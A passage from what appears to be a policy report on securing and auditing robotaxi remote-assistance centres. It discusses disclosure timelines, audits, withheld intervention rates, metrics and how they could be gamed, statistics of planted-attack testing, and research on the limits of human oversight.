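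Much of the conflict disappears if a company gives different people different details at different times.

| Who needs to know | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| People and organisations directly affected | As soon as the company knows | What happened and what they should check |
| Regulators | Within the legal deadline, with corrections as facts emerge | Everything material, in words as well as video, including the company's own part |
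| Companies that may have the same weakness | Within days, in confidence | How to recognise the problem and close it |
| The public | After the repair, or by a fixed date | The cause, the harm and the correction, without instructions for repeating the attack |

The fixed date matters because a company can always find a reason to wait for a more complete repair. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often give the maker 90 days before they publish. A vehicle company may need longer if it has to replace parts, but an independent body should approve the extension, since the company has an interest in never publishing.

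## Judging whether the arrangements work

A company that corrects a weakness still has to find out whether the correction works. The airport's written call-back rule shows that the procedure exists, and telephone records can show that operators follow it. But an impostor might still succeed, perhaps by getting a false number into the company's directory, so somebody has to test the procedure by posing as an impostor.

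Companies often present evidence that a procedure exists as evidence that it stops attacks. The table compares four common sources of evidence.

| Source | Does a procedure exist? | Do staff follow it? | Does it stop attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Good evidence for the date of issue | Some, if the certifier sampled records | Almost none |
| Audit | Good evidence | Good for the sites and days the auditors saw | Little, unless the auditors staged attacks |
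| Drill | Little, since a team may improvise | Good for the people who took part | Some, for the attack in the drill |
| Incident record | Little | Some, where investigators checked | Good evidence of failure, weak evidence of success |

Tesla's ISO/SAE 21434 certification, for example, is not evidence of how long a thief could use an operator's account.

If attackers target a fleet once every five years on average, even a company with useless defences has an 82% chance of a clean incident record in any one year. An attack that nobody notices also leaves the record clean.

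### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the auditors reviewed training and daily practice, and checked whether staff were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them remotely. They found that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry best practice. The audit is therefore evidence that procedures exist and that staff follow them, at least at the centre the auditors visited. None of the other six companies reported an outside audit of its remote assistance.

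SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) is a 25-page document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It defines remote assistance, gives examples of when a vehicle might request help, and suggests training. Its published summary does not mention security. Aurora, a consortium member, told the senator that it "led the charge" on the definitions. The companies know the work best, but they are unlikely to write a standard they would not meet.

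Waymo states in its letter that the audit "included cybersecurity", but does not mention this in its announcement. The auditors might have read a password policy, or they might have tried to log in as somebody else, which would be much stronger evidence. The announcement does not include the auditors' report, and Waymo does not disclose in either document how many sessions the auditors examined, which of the four centres they visited or whether they found anything to correct.

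A month after the announcement, the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's assistants, and three weeks later an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Neither event was an attack, and neither proves the auditors wrong. A company can define remote assistance properly and train its staff well, yet still have too few people on duty during a blackout.

Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its work with emergency crews. The review included closed-course tests of whether the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an accident scene, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Such tests are better evidence than a review of documents, but they cover only staged situations. Nearly two years later, Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which an officer directing one of its cars was obstructed.

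Auditors could test remote assistance in a similar way, by phoning the centre under a false identity or showing assistants old camera pictures on a training system. They could also use a newer document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, which the consortium published in August 2026. It covers how companies train, qualify and assess assistants.

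### Why intervention rates stay secret

All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and expansion plans. Tesla and May Mobility also gave commercial reasons, and May Mobility added that different companies' figures would not be comparable. Interiano wrote that the frequency at Aurora varies and that operational details are proprietary. Nuro cited confidentiality and security. Motional and Zoox did not claim that the information was secret.

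Markey's office wants to know how often the cars request help because the rate would show how autonomous they are. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, since the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Waymo has a point, because a company could halve its requests by making its cars less cautious, and asking for help can be the right decision, as it was for the car in Austin.

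Without knowing how often the cars request help, outsiders cannot judge whether 70 assistants are enough for a surge, or how many cars an intruder in one centre could mislead. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It could give a regulator three figures in confidence: how many requests the cars send, how many a person answers before the car resolves them, and how many answers change what the car does. Because competitors would not see these figures, trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them from the regulator.

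California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists reports on collisions, braking events, mileage, system failures and immobilised vehicles, but none on assistance requests. A state law approved in September 2026 will add requirements from July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for their support, unless the wider mobile network fails. The state will also publish quarterly statistics for each company, including figures on immobilised cars and how quickly field technicians respond. The law does not specifically require companies to record how long cars wait for a remote answer, so regulators may struggle to enforce the staffing rule.

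Even a published count can mislead if its definition is loose. The California Public Utilities Commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that it sometimes takes an expert review to tell whether help was necessary. It released its total for the blackout but maintained that the stoppage figures in its quarterly reports are confidential. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wants local authorities to be able to obtain the number, length and location of these stops, and to test companies' emergency plans in joint exercises.

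### Five measures and how to game them

Several companies already check their operators' routine work. Tesla, for example, audits selected sessions every week to see whether operators took the right action. A company could start with the five measures below to judge its defences against attacks. The time limits are suggestions.

| Measure | Definition | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed planted attacks | Share of planted attacks that nobody reports within five minutes | Plant easy attacks; warn the shift; report everything as suspicious |
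| Time to isolate an account | Time from the first report of misuse until every session has ended and vehicles reject the account's commands | Start the clock only when an analyst confirms the misuse; test at 10 a.m. on a weekday |
| Waiting time under surge | Time within which 95% of requests get an answer, in the busiest 15 minutes of the month and in a surge drill | Let cars cancel and resend requests, which resets the clock; answer carelessly |
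| Commands rejected by the vehicle | Share of deliberately unsafe commands that the vehicle refuses on a test track or in simulation | Send only absurd commands, such as a path through a wall |
| Overdue corrections | Number of security corrections past their original deadline, with the age of the oldest | Move the deadline; relabel the problem as minor; never record it |

A second measure can reveal some gaming of the first. Operators who improve their detection score by reporting everything will also file more false reports, and those who answer faster during a surge by approving whatever they see should have a higher error rate.

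The surge measure uses the busiest 15 minutes because a daily figure can hide a serious delay. Suppose a fleet sends 72,000 requests in a day, and 1,000 of them wait ten minutes during an attack while the rest wait five seconds. The average wait is only 13 seconds. The fleet would also still meet a target of answering 95% of requests within five seconds, because the attack delayed only 1.4% of them.

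The number of rejected commands is the hardest measure to interpret. If vehicles on the road seldom reject a command, the operators may be careful, or the vehicles may be accepting commands they should refuse. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but it gives no results. The tests should also include false answers to factual questions, because the car in Austin accepted one.

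Someone outside the control room should run the tests and keep the original deadlines, so that managers cannot choose easy attacks or move a deadline to improve their own figures.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a company plants 300 attacks and its operators catch all of them. They may still miss some attacks, because a team with a low miss rate can get through 300 tests by luck. If p is the true miss rate and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a miss rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. For n tests without a miss, the limit is:

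p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Planted attacks | Missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Even a 1% miss rate gives an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

At three or four tests a shift, one assistant would take about four months to face 300 planted attacks, so a company will want to pool results from many assistants. But one badly trained person may miss several attacks, so the pooled tests are not fully independent. Suppose ten assistants take 30 tests each, and the correlation between results from the same assistant is 0.1. The 300 tests then provide as much information as about 77 independent ones (300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)). If the assistants miss no attacks, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 4% instead of 1%.

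A bigger problem is that attackers don't choose their methods at random from the company's list of tests. Suppose one planted attack in 200 uses old camera pictures, and operators miss 80% of those but catch everything else. Their overall miss rate is 0.4%, and they have a 30% chance of catching all of 300 planted attacks. If they do, the company could correctly report that its miss rate is probably below 1%. But an attacker who always used old pictures would succeed four times out of five.

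Attackers can strike in the last hour of a night shift or wait for a blackout. Operators who see planted test attacks every day may be more alert than they would be if they saw only real attacks, which are rare. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve these problems.

The company can report results for each type of attack separately. To show that the miss rate is probably below 5% for each of six types, it needs 60 tests of each with no misses, or 360 in total. It should also pay a red team to look for an attack that works, and reward the team for finding one, because the company can learn from a successful attack what to repair. It would learn very little from another hundred tests of a familiar attack with no misses.

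### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Test results matter because lawmakers and companies often treat the presence of a human overseer as a safeguard in itself. Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticised this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. The research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They often follow bad advice from the algorithm and override good advice.

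Green concluded that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by giving an official the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the evidence.

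The robotaxi companies' assurances to Senator Markey are open to a similar objection. The assistant and the car are supposed to safeguard each other, but in Austin both failed on the same question. A regulator who accepted the assurances without test results might approve a service that neither protects well.

Other scholars accept much of the evidence against human oversight but would keep the overseers. Sterz and colleagues set out the four conditions for effective oversight that Ditz and colleagues adopted. Their framework implies that a company can improve bad oversight by finding which condition is missing. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), would assume that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and build institutions to check them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that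 people can have roles other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down or taking responsibility for it. They want lawmakers to specify which role a person has and give that person what the role requires.

These replies show how oversight could work, but not that it does in a particular control room. Green's demand for evidence beforehand therefore seems right for remote operations too, though the criticism applies to some tasks more than others. An assistant checking whether a cabin is empty has a clear question and can usually answer it from the picture. Noticing a rare attack without any prompt is much more like the tasks that Green doubts people can do.

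### Management systems and actual breaches

Some studies compare organisations' security arrangements with their later breaches, and the best known cover American hospitals, which must report large leaks of patient data. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and the technology was less effective in hospitals that seemed to have adopted security practices mainly for show. But the researchers inferred which hospitals these were from characteristics such as size and age, rather than by observing staff.

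Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that formally attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which include protecting patient data. These hospitals at first had fewer breaches by outsiders than similar hospitals, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders, which gives a robotaxi company no reason to expect a similar certificate to protect it from a bribed operator.

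Comparisons between hospitals that take security seriously and those that don't may miss other differences between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which organisations to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied workplace injuries using inspections that California's safety regulator had assigned at random. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to security, because those inspectors could impose fines and none of the injuries came from attackers.

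There are too few robotaxi companies for a regulator to repeat that experiment using entire companies. But a company with dozens of shift teams could inspect a randomly chosen half of them, then stage the same attacks on every team a month later.
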